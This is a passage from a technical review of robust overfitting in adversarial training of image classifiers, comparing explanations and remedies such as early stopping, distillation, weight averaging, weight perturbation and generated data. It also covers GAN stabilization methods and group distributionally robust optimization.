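Standard remedies for overfitting worked less well than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tuned penalties on large weights, cutout (masking a patch of each image) and mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels). Final robust accuracy with these methods ranged from 44.8% to 51.2%, compared with 53.1% from early stopping. Only extra data raised peak robust accuracy substantially. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier raised the peak to 59.8%, but accuracy then fluctuated so much that it averaged 52.9% over the last epochs.

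### A failure of generalization

The falling test accuracy could be another case of a learner defeating the attack's search. If so, accuracy under a weak attack would hold up better than accuracy under a strong one, as it did for networks trained with one-step attacks. The results of Wang and colleagues for PGD training show the opposite:

| Network and dataset | Version | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
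|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | best | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 |
| | final | 46.2% | 42.3% | 3.9 |
| Wide network, CIFAR-10 | best | 56.6% | 51.9% | 4.7 |
| | final | 48.5% | 45.9% | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | best | 29.7% | 24.8% | 4.9 |
| | final | 22.5% | 19.8% | 2.7 |

The gap between the two attacks narrows during training, so PGD is not becoming less effective against the network. The learner is also solving its training problem. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* notes that, as Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018, a network can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set but do much worse on test images.

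Robust overfitting is a failure of generalization, and researchers disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to the training data, others to how the two players are optimized or to the adversary's objective.

### Too little data and images that are too hard

A network that fits noise in its training labels must do worse on new data than on old. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a version of this for adversarial training with a squared loss. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, R the training loss on unaltered inputs, ρ the largest allowed perturbation, and L a bound on how quickly the model's output can change with its input. The gap between the robust test and training losses is then at least

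σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

No model can have a test loss below the label noise variance σ², and a perturbation can change an output by at most Lρ. Suppose σ² = 0.25, Lρ = 0.1, and the training loss without perturbations is R = 0.04. The robust training loss is then at most (√0.04 + 0.1)² = 0.09, so the gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The bound also applies to ordinary training, where ρ = 0, so label noise alone cannot explain why long training harms mainly robust accuracy.

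The difference probably arises because an attacker can exploit memorized details that are harmless on unaltered images. Suppose a network has memorized one training image by adding +0.01 or −0.01 to the weight on each of the 3,072 input values, in a pattern that matches that image. Changing each value of a new image by 8/255 in a random direction shifts the score by only about 0.02, because the contributions mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each change so that the contributions all add up, which shifts the score by 0.96.

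Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for the images that force a network to memorize. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each at its peak. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, which Lee and Chung call robustly unlearnable, and all 60 correctly classified another 21,899. For a larger network, the unlearnable set shrank to 1,559 images, so most of the original 5,217 are too hard for the small network rather than mislabelled.

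Next, they built training sets from the learnable images, replacing up to 20% with unlearnable ones. PGD training overfitted more severely as the share of unlearnable images rose. The size of the training set, the attack and the optimizer stayed the same, so this is good evidence that hard images cause the decline.

One explanation for robust overfitting is that, late in training, the gradient comes almost entirely from images the network cannot learn, and the network can fit these only through incidental details. With two classes and a score z that is positive for the correct class, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) and its slope has magnitude 1/(1 + e^z). This magnitude is 0.007 for an image the network has learned, with z = 5, and 0.5 for one it cannot learn, with z = 0.

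Softer labels remove this pressure. In adversarial distillation, the learner imitates the output probabilities of a robust teacher network instead of fitting fixed labels. If the teacher gives each class a probability of ½, the loss becomes

½ log(1 + e^(−z)) + ½ log(1 + e^z),

whose slope at z = 0 is zero. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. One was confident on the unlearnable images (average entropy 0.06) and the other uncertain (1.88, where the maximum for ten classes is 2.30). Students of the confident teacher lost 7.2 points of robust accuracy on average between their peak and the end of training, while students of the uncertain one lost 0.5. The teachers differed in other ways too, but entropy on these images also predicted student robustness across a larger collection. The teachers' own robustness correlated negatively with it.

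Lee and Chung also prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that robust test error goes to zero if every training image is learnable and stays near one half or above if a few are not. The proof assumes that the training attack can change only the part of the image that carries the class signal, while the test attack can change the whole image. A real PGD attack would also target the memorized details during training, so the theorem probably overstates how much the unlearnable images raise robust test error.

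The number of hard images does not seem to determine how much robust accuracy declines. Wide networks have far fewer unlearnable images than a ResNet-18, but in Wang and colleagues' runs the wide network lost 6.1 points under AutoAttack and the ResNet-18 lost 5.2.

### A learner that outgrows the attacker

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game that stays balanced while the learning rate is high. The attack adds what they call non-robust features, faint patterns that are typical of another class and can be added or removed by small perturbations. At a high learning rate, the learner cannot fit these patterns, so robust accuracy levels off on both training and test images. When the learning rate drops, the learner can draw finer boundaries around individual images and starts to memorize the patterns.

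They tested this by collecting the attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and testing later versions of the network on them. Later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not been dropped, and most of them correctly if it had.

Suppose the attack adds faint cat patterns to a training picture of a dog. To fit that picture, the network has to associate those patterns with the label "dog". An attacker can then add more cat patterns to a test picture of a cat, and the network will call it a dog. So if the network often mistook attacked dogs for cats in training before the learning rate drop, it should increasingly mistake attacked cats for dogs on the test set afterward. Wang and colleagues found this correlation between opposite errors. It grew steadily after the learning rate fell and stayed near zero when the rate did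 not change.

Changing either player's strength changed the amount of overfitting:

- **Learning rate.** Without a drop, there was no overfitting by the end of the run. A drop at any time triggered it, and larger drops made it worse.
- **Attack strength.** As the per-pixel limit in training rose from 0 to 20, overfitting first increased, peaked at a limit of about 10, and then decreased. Very weak attacks leave little to memorize, and very strong ones are hard to fit even at a low learning rate.

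To rebalance the game, they proposed ReBAT, which uses a smaller drop in the learning rate and keeps the network's outputs close to those of a copy whose weights are a running average of its own. ReBAT++ also strengthens the attack after the drop. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Training method | Unaltered images, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|
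| PGD | 84.7% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| ReBAT | 81.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| ReBAT++ | 78.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

ReBAT also made long training useful again. When it was combined with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.2% to 51.3% as training increased from 200 to 500 epochs.

These experiments show that the learning-rate drop matters, but describing PGD training as a game may explain less than it seems to, because the learner and attacker do not cycle. "Imbalance" means that the learner can fit nearly every attacked training image. Anything that makes these images harder to fit should reduce robust overfitting, whether it changes the learner, the attack or the data. The game account is therefore compatible with memorization of hard images, and mainly adds an explanation of when that memorization begins.

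### An adversary with a different objective

Cevher and his co-authors attribute robust overfitting to the mismatch between cross-entropy, which PGD maximizes, and classification errors. Their method, BETA, gives the adversary and the learner different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. For each wrong class, the adversary searches for the perturbation that most increases that class's score relative to the true class's score, and it keeps the best of these perturbations. The learner minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed examples.

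With this objective, if the largest margin is positive, the perturbation fools the classifier, and otherwise no allowed perturbation does. The drawback is that ten classes require nine searches per image.

A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, and its best and final checkpoints were compared. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training method | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
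|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA removed almost all of the decline, but with ten steps it did not raise the peak, and under APGD the decline was only 1.8 points to begin with. Differences of a point or two may mean little, because the final PGD-trained network scored higher under APGD than under 40-step PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack.

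This evidence does not establish that robust overfitting is an artifact of the wrong objective. ReBAT keeps the cross-entropy attack and hardly overfits, and extra data helps without any change to the attack, so the mismatch is not enough to cause the decline. BETA might work because its perturbations are harder to fit, which would make it another way to strengthen the attacker. A theory of how it generalizes would help, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the method again, leaves how many training examples it needs to future work.

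### Features shared between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that robust overfitting occurs when a network stops using features shared between classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Recognizing wheels does not tell cars from trucks, but it rules out cats and ships, and wheels may be harder to attack than a small detail that only cars have.

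One study measured how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributes to each class's score, averaged over attacked test images. It then summed the similarity of these contributions over all pairs of classes to get one number for the whole network. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, this number rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint and fell to 9.0 by the end, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. The number changed little with distillation, which reduces overfitting, and was 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting in one-step training.

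A small model shows why training might discard useful features. There are three classes. Each has one feature of its own and shares one with each other class. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the attack can change every feature by ε. The classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to each shared one. When an image of class 1 is compared with class 2, the feature they share cancels out, but the feature that class 1 shares with class 3 still helps. The attack picks whichever rival class is harder to rule out, so the average margin is

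w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − 0.56σ − 2ε).

The term 0.56σ appears because the attack benefits from the weaker of two random features. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the second bracket becomes negative at ε ≈ 0.36, while the first stays positive up to 0.5. For ε between these values, training to maximize the average margin sets w₂ to zero, but Wei and colleagues prove that any increase in w₂ up to w₁ makes the classifier more likely to classify correctly under attack.

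The model has no finite training set, so it cannot overfit. Its classifier does worse because the average margin is a poor proxy for the number of errors, which is closer to Cevher's objection than to memorization. The evidence from real networks is correlational, and memorizing individual images could be the cause of the loss of shared features.

Wei and colleagues also argue that their account explains why overfitting is milder when the training attack is very strong. Robust accuracy dropped by 5.3 points at a per-pixel limit of 8, 4.6 at 12 and 3.2 at 16. But peak accuracy was lower at the larger limits, so the drop was between 10% and 12% of the peak in each case.

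### Separating the explanations

Ordinary PGD training includes hard images, a learning-rate drop and a cross-entropy attack, and changing any one of them can reduce the decline in robust test accuracy. Each change may help by stopping the classifier from fitting the hardest training images with near certainty. Lee and Chung's results support this. Students of the confident teacher ended with about 96% robust accuracy on the training images and students of the uncertain teacher with about 83%, but the latter did better on the test images even though both groups saw the same hard images.

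Measuring robust accuracy on the training images under a common strong attack could also separate BETA's explanation from the others. If a PGD-trained network and a BETA-trained network reach the same accuracy but only the PGD-trained one declines on test images, the adversary's objective matters in its own right. If the BETA-trained network fits fewer training images, its stronger attack is enough to explain the result. To test the role of shared features, one could preserve them directly, without softening the labels, and see whether the decline disappears.

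### Robust accuracy with generated data

Extra data has raised robust accuracy more than any other remedy. The usual source is now a diffusion model trained on the same CIFAR-10 images as the classifier, so no new photographs are involved. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Their comparison for a per-pixel limit of 8 includes:

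| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network, 34 layers | none | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| Wide network, 28 layers | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Wide network, 28 layers | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| Wide network, 28 layers | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Wide network, 70 layers | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
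| Vision transformer | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Vision transformer with aligned features | 50 million | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

In the last row, training also pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of the diffusion model. The larger networks had more training data, so the table does not show how much of the later gains came from size alone.

With a million generated images, doubling the length of training still helped slightly, whereas in PGD training on the real images alone, robust test accuracy typically peaks soon after the first learning-rate drop. Enough generated data therefore seems to suppress robust overfitting, though Lee and Chung still observed it in 2026 when training on the original 50,000 images.

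It is less clear why images from a model trained only on the training set should help. Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main factor and point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. If so, generated images may help partly by reducing the share of hard images that a network would otherwise memorize.

The gains are also slowing. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) had already reported 73.71% under AutoAttack, higher than any result in the table, and estimated that accuracy levels off below 100% however much data and computation training uses. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that its best network misclassified. Some perturbations within the limit apparently change what an image shows, so a classifier that keeps the original label for such an image is not necessarily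 better.

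## GAN stabilization methods applied to adversarial robustness

Several remedies for robust overfitting resemble methods that stabilize GANs, but they may work for different reasons. Adversarial training restarts the attack on every batch, whereas a GAN's discriminator carries over between updates, so the classifier and the attack have little opportunity to cycle. Methods that only damp rotation should therefore help classifiers little, and methods that improve generalization should help more.

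### Averaging the weights

Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, kept a running average of the generator's weights and updated it after every step:

new average = β (old average) + (1 − β)(current weights).

Training never uses this average, so the two players move exactly as before. Only the final images come from the averaged generator.

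On the game f = xy, the averaged point also circles the solution without converging, but on a smaller circle whose radius goes to zero as β approaches 1. With alternating updates, a step size of 0.1 and β = 0.999, this circle is about a hundred times smaller than the one without averaging. A uniform average, which gives every step equal weight, converges on this game but did worse on images. The table gives the FID scores, with the uniform average started after 100,000 iterations.

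| Dataset | No averaging | Running average, β = 0.9999 | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.84 | 12.56 | 16.59 |
| STL-10 | 22.33 | 19.64 | 26.11 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 24.59 | 21.83 | 26.77 |

Yazıcı and colleagues suspect that the generator drifts between regions of parameter space, so a long uniform average mixes parameters that do not belong together. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, averaging over roughly the last ten steps (β = 0.9) lowered the FID only from 18.14 to 17.82, while averaging over about 10,000 steps (β = 0.9999) lowered it to 12.91. The average therefore mostly removes slow movements, which could come from cycling or from slow wandering caused by gradient noise.

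Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, applied the same running average of weights to classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a strong combination of attacks by 1.41 percentage points, from 50.80%. When training also used 500,000 extra images, the gain was 0.73 points. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

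Averaging does not prevent robust overfitting, however. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training method | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% | 42.31% | 5.20 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 |
| Averaged weights and softer labels | 49.82% | 49.37% | 0.45 |

The path the weights take probably explains the difference from GANs. If the weights circle a good solution, their average lies near it, but if they drift away in one direction, the average follows about 1,000 steps behind (for β = 0.999) and then gets worse too.

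*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, introduced the method in the last row, which combines averaging with distillation from previously trained networks. Across five datasets, the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 3.72 to 6.68 points. In the table, its peak equals that of averaging alone, which suggests that the softer labels from distillation stopped the decline. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) supports this reading, reporting that well-tuned distillation from a robust teacher can suppress the decline without averaging, whereas the effect of averaging may depend strongly on its starting epoch and on β.

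The teacher has to be good, though. Lee and Chung found that a classifier overfits less if its teacher is a copy of the same network from the point in training where it performed best, but overfits more if the copy comes from the end of training.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) proposes that weight averaging helps more once something else has reduced robust overfitting. The evidence is mixed. When Wang and colleagues raised the per-pixel limit of the training attack from 8 to 12 after the learning-rate drop, the averaged network exceeded 57% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 55.05% for averaging alone. But Gowal and colleagues found that averaging helped less with extra data, which also reduces overfitting.

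### Limits on steepness

In a GAN, R1 and spectral normalization restrain the adversary, which is the discriminator, by limiting its steepness. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) proposed spectral normalization in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* as a computationally light way to stabilize the discriminator. In adversarial training, the learner is the network that can be limited this way, and the limit directly reduces the damage an attack can do.

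Suppose the score of the true class exceeds every other score by at least m, and this margin changes by at most K per unit of distance in the input. No perturbation shorter than m/K can change the prediction. Perturbations are usually limited to a total length of 128/255, or about 0.5, so an image with a margin of 1 is safe from every allowed perturbation if K is below about 2.

Spectral normalization limits K by capping the largest singular value of each layer. A network can stretch its input by at most the product of these values, provided its activation functions do not stretch it further. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) applied the technique to adversarial training to improve generalization. However, the product can be much larger than the network's true slope, so a strict limit may leave the classifier without enough capacity to fit the attacked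 images.

Penalties on input gradients also change their purpose. If the loss is nearly linear within the per-pixel limit ε, the worst perturbation moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and

worst-case loss ≈ clean loss + ε (sum of the absolute values of the input gradient).

Penalizing the classifier's input gradient thus replaces the attack with a faster computation, whereas R1 penalizes the adversary. The replacement fails when the loss is curved. Suppose the loss is 0.1 + 2t², where t is the fraction of its range the attack has covered. The slope at the original image (t = 0) is zero, so the penalty is zero, but the loss at t = 1 is 2.1. According to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), methods that penalize input gradients, curvature or departures from linearity train quickly but only match the robustness of ordinary adversarial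 training.

Vanishing gradients show up as poor images in a GAN, but they can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Gowal and colleagues saw a partial form of this with MART, a training loss that treats misclassified examples differently from correctly classified ones. One large network trained with MART had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under stronger attacks.

### Perturbing the weights

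Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method that the 2020 paper introduces, adds a second adversary, which changes the classifier's weights. Each training step has four parts:

1. Attack every image in the batch with ten PGD steps.
2. Move the weights one gradient step in the direction that raises the average loss on the attacked images. The change in each layer may be at most a small fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights.
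3. Compute the learner's gradient at the perturbed weights.
4. Undo the weight perturbation and apply the gradient from part 3 to the original weights.

This method aims for a flat minimum, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and takes only about 8% more time than ordinary adversarial training. During adversarial training with PGD on CIFAR-10, the loss on attacked images was flat around the weights until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The loss around the weights then became steeper as the gap between training and test robustness grew. By epoch 200, a ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images.

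With γ = 0.005, AWP raised the peak robust accuracy of this network under 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. In an experiment with γ = 0.01, it raised final accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy under AutoAttack fell only slightly with AWP, from a peak of 50.09% to a final 49.85%. On a wide network, AWP raised peak accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. It added only half a percentage point to a method that trains on 500,000 extra images.

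The direction of the weight perturbation matters. Random perturbations flattened the loss only when γ was at least 0.6, more than 100 times larger than for AWP, and even then they did not improve robustness because they made the network hard to train. Flatness alone is also not enough for robustness. Early stopping gave the flattest loss among the methods compared but not the highest test robustness, and increasing AWP's γ to 0.02 flattened the loss further but lowered accuracy.

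AWP and extragradient both take a trial step, compute a gradient there and apply it from the starting point, but extragradient's trial step lowers the learner's loss, while AWP's raises it. On the game f = xy, where the learner controls x, AWP would have no effect because the learner's gradient is y at every x. Its success with classifiers therefore cannot come from damping the kind of rotation that occurs in this game.

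Gradient penalties may flatten the loss in GANs as a side effect. Berard and colleagues found that the discriminator's loss was much more sharply curved with respect to its weights with the non-saturating loss than with WGAN-GP, and they attribute the difference to WGAN-GP's gradient penalty.

### The adversary's speed and strength

A GAN's timescale ratio controls how closely the discriminator follows the generator without changing the objective. The closest equivalent in adversarial training is the number of attack steps. Gowal and colleagues report that training with fewer than seven steps often produces gradient masking instead of robustness, unless one takes special care, and that using more than ten brought no significant improvement. Additional steps help little once the attack is close to a best response.

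The size of the perturbation, by contrast, changes the objective itself. Gowal and colleagues trained with larger per-pixel limits than the limit of 8 used in testing:

| Training limit | Unaltered images | Under attack | Under attack, with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 8.8 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 58.72% |
| 9.6 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 58.77% |

The standard deviation under attack was about 0.25 points over ten baseline runs, so the one-point gain without extra data is probably real, but the 0.36-point gain with extra data could be noise.

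Changing the attack objective used in training can reduce robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained against an attack that maximizes the margin by which a wrong class beats the true one. Accuracy under a 40-step margin attack rose from 53.87% to 54.72%, but accuracy under their strongest attacks fell from 50.80% to 48.79%. This is evidence against simply replacing cross-entropy with the margin, a change one might infer from Cevher's argument. It does not refute BETA, which searches separately for each wrong class.

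Slowing a generator relative to its discriminator tends to stabilize a GAN, but in adversarial training, slowing the classifier by cutting its learning rate sets off robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that when they divided the learning rate by 2 instead of 10, the robust accuracy of the averaged weights peaked higher and then declined only very slightly. The usual timescale argument cannot explain the overfitting, because the attack was already close to its best response before the cut. The cut instead changed how well the classifier could fit individual images.

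### Extragradient and the adversary's memory

Extragradient and optimistic updates are direct cures for rotation, but even in GANs their benefits have been uneven. Berard and colleagues found ordinary gradient descent unstable on a small mixture of Gaussians and used extragradient instead, but gained little from it on images. Yazıcı and colleagues compared several methods on a mixture of 16 Gaussians, measuring the distance between the generated and real distributions:

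| Method | Without averaging | With a running average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0419 | 0.0251 |
| Optimistic Adam | 0.0494 | 0.0431 |
| Consensus optimization | 0.0286 | 0.0252 |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | 0.0363 | 0.0246 |

Averaging improved every method, so Yazıcı and colleagues conclude that the other remedies leave some cycling. The experiment does not establish this, because averaging could also have helped by removing noise.

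Wang and colleagues did not include extragradient or optimistic updates among the methods they compared for classifiers, and there is a theoretical reason to expect little from them. If the attack finds the best response, the learner is minimizing the max function Φ, and minimizing a smooth function involves no rotation. Suppose Φ = ½ax². Gradient descent with step size h multiplies x by 1 − ha, while extragradient multiplies it by 1 − ha + h²a². For ha = ½, the factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so extragradient is slower. It also needs a second attack on each batch, which roughly doubles the computation.

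The results for classifiers mostly fit the prediction that methods for countering rotation matter less. Softer labels and weight perturbation nearly eliminate the late decline in robust accuracy, although neither targets rotation. Weight averaging fits less well because it raises peak robust accuracy even though there is probably no cycle to average out. But averaging also helps networks trained without an adversary, where Gowal and colleagues note that it finds flatter solutions and approximates an ensemble of several networks. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) describes the averaged weights as an attempt to find the centre of a local minimum. Averaging can therefore improve generalization in a classifier as well as remove cycling from a generator.

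The prediction assumes that the attack restarts on every batch. "Free" adversarial training keeps each perturbation for the next update, so rotation could matter there, and an optimistic update would add little computation because the previous gradient is already available. Another GAN remedy trains the discriminator on samples from a mixture of past generators. This remedy has a counterpart for learned attackers, which have past versions to keep, but not for attacks that restart on every batch. Language models can train against a population of learned attackers.

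## Group distributionally robust optimization in overparameterized networks

In group DRO, the adversary's best response is to put all its weight on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO fails because a network with enough parameters to fit every training example can bring all the group losses close to zero, and the adversary's choice then makes no difference. The failure does not come from a lagging discriminator or a weak attack, since the adversary's best response is easy to find.

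### The training algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × the example's loss), then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, with the step size multiplied by the group's weight.

In practice, training uses small batches and momentum. A group whose loss stays high gains weight exponentially. If two groups start with equal weights and keep losses of 1.0 and 0.2, updating both weights at every step with η = 0.01 multiplies the ratio of the weights by exp(0.008) per step, so the ratio is about 55 to 1 after 500 steps.

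Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched entirely to the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm shifts weight between groups gradually, and it takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. They proved that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the worst-group loss of the averaged iterate after T steps approaches the best possible value at the rate 1/√T.

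The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the problem is still nonconvex-concave for them, so GDA with separated learning rates can find nearly stationary points.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues showed that the group DRO solution also minimizes a weighted sum of the group losses for some fixed weights, though finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For nonconvex losses there may be no such weights, so the weights may have to change during training. Suppose the learner controls a number x between 0 and 1, and the two groups' losses are √x and √(1 − x). The worst-group loss is lowest at x = ½, where both losses are about 0.71. But every weighted sum of the two losses is concave, so its minimum is at 0 or 1, where one group has a loss of 1. A learner that always steps to reduce the worse group's loss returns to ½ from either side.

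### Results on three datasets

Each dataset contains a cue that is spuriously correlated with the label. The groups are the combinations of label and cue.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
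| MultiNLI | does one sentence imply, contradict or leave open another | words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with such a word |

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the images and a pretrained BERT on the text. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the training and test data.

| Regularization | Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
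| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% / 60.0% | 100.0% / 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 99.9% / 41.1% | 100.0% / 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9% / 65.7% | 99.0% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | Waterbirds | 35.7% / 21.3% | 97.5% / 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 40.4% / 37.8% | 93.4% / 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% / 6.7% | 74.2% / 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 14.2% / 25.0% | 85.1% / 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6% / 66.0% | 83.3% / 77.7% |

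With standard settings, both methods fitted nearly every training example. Group DRO did not help on CelebA and barely helped on MultiNLI. It did help on Waterbirds, so the group weights had some effect there even though the model fitted the training data perfectly.

The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, and early stopping meant training the image models for one epoch instead of 50 or 300. Both prevented a perfect fit, and average-loss training then did even worse on the rare groups than before. A network that cannot fit every example makes its errors where they add least to the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land contribute only about 1% of it. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so errors on these birds raise its objective much more. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help and only early stopping worked.

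Sagawa and colleagues reported that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In their most careful comparison, which tuned the penalty and stopping time for every method, worst-group accuracy with average-loss training was 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI. With group DRO it was 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, while average accuracy fell by one to four points. Training with fixed weights that made each group count equally came close to group DRO on the image datasets (88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA) but reached only 64.8% on MultiNLI. Weights based on group size do not account for differences in how hard the MultiNLI groups are to fit.

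These figures may slightly overstate the method's performance. The tuning used worst-group validation accuracy, and Sagawa and colleagues had made the Waterbirds validation set more balanced than the training set. They acknowledge that tuning would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

Small groups also generalize worse than large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so the adversary keeps weight on the small group even after that group's training loss has fallen below the others'. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds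 and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the training groups are not exactly right. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% when it minimized average loss.

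### Which solution training chooses when all losses vanish

If every group's loss is zero, the weighted sum is zero for any choice of weights. A model that fits all the training data therefore minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss, even if it recognizes waterbirds by the water in the background and has memorized the exceptions. Since all such models have the same loss, the group weights matter only if they affect which one gradient descent reaches.

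For classifiers trained with the usual logistic loss, they mostly do not. Take a linear model with two parameters, a and b, and two training examples whose margins are a and b. (The margin is the model's score for an example, with its sign flipped if the label is negative, so a positive margin means a correct prediction.) The logistic loss of a well-fitted example is almost exactly e^(−margin). If the first example has weight w, the training loss is about

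w e^(−a) + e^(−b).

Gradient descent with small steps from a = b = 0 gives

a = ln(1 + wt), b = ln(1 + t),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. Only the ratio a/b matters for the model's decisions, since scaling both parameters leaves every prediction the same. With w = 100:

| t | a | b | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 10⁶ | 18.4 | 13.8 | 1.33 |
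| 10¹² | 32.2 | 27.6 | 1.17 |

The weight adds at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to a, while both parameters grow without limit, so the ratio tends to 1. A ratio of 1 gives the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given length. The same happens for any data that a linear model can separate. The reason, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, is that weighting an example three times as heavily is the same as including three copies of it, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

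The table also shows why early stopping works. The weights have a large effect at the start, and it wears off very slowly.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this in real networks. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights shifted the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of images classified as dogs. Differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random initialization. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, but weighting evidently changed little. Penalties on large parameters restored some of the effect, as the calculation above would suggest,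 since they stop a and b from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units but does not penalize large parameters, did not restore the effect.

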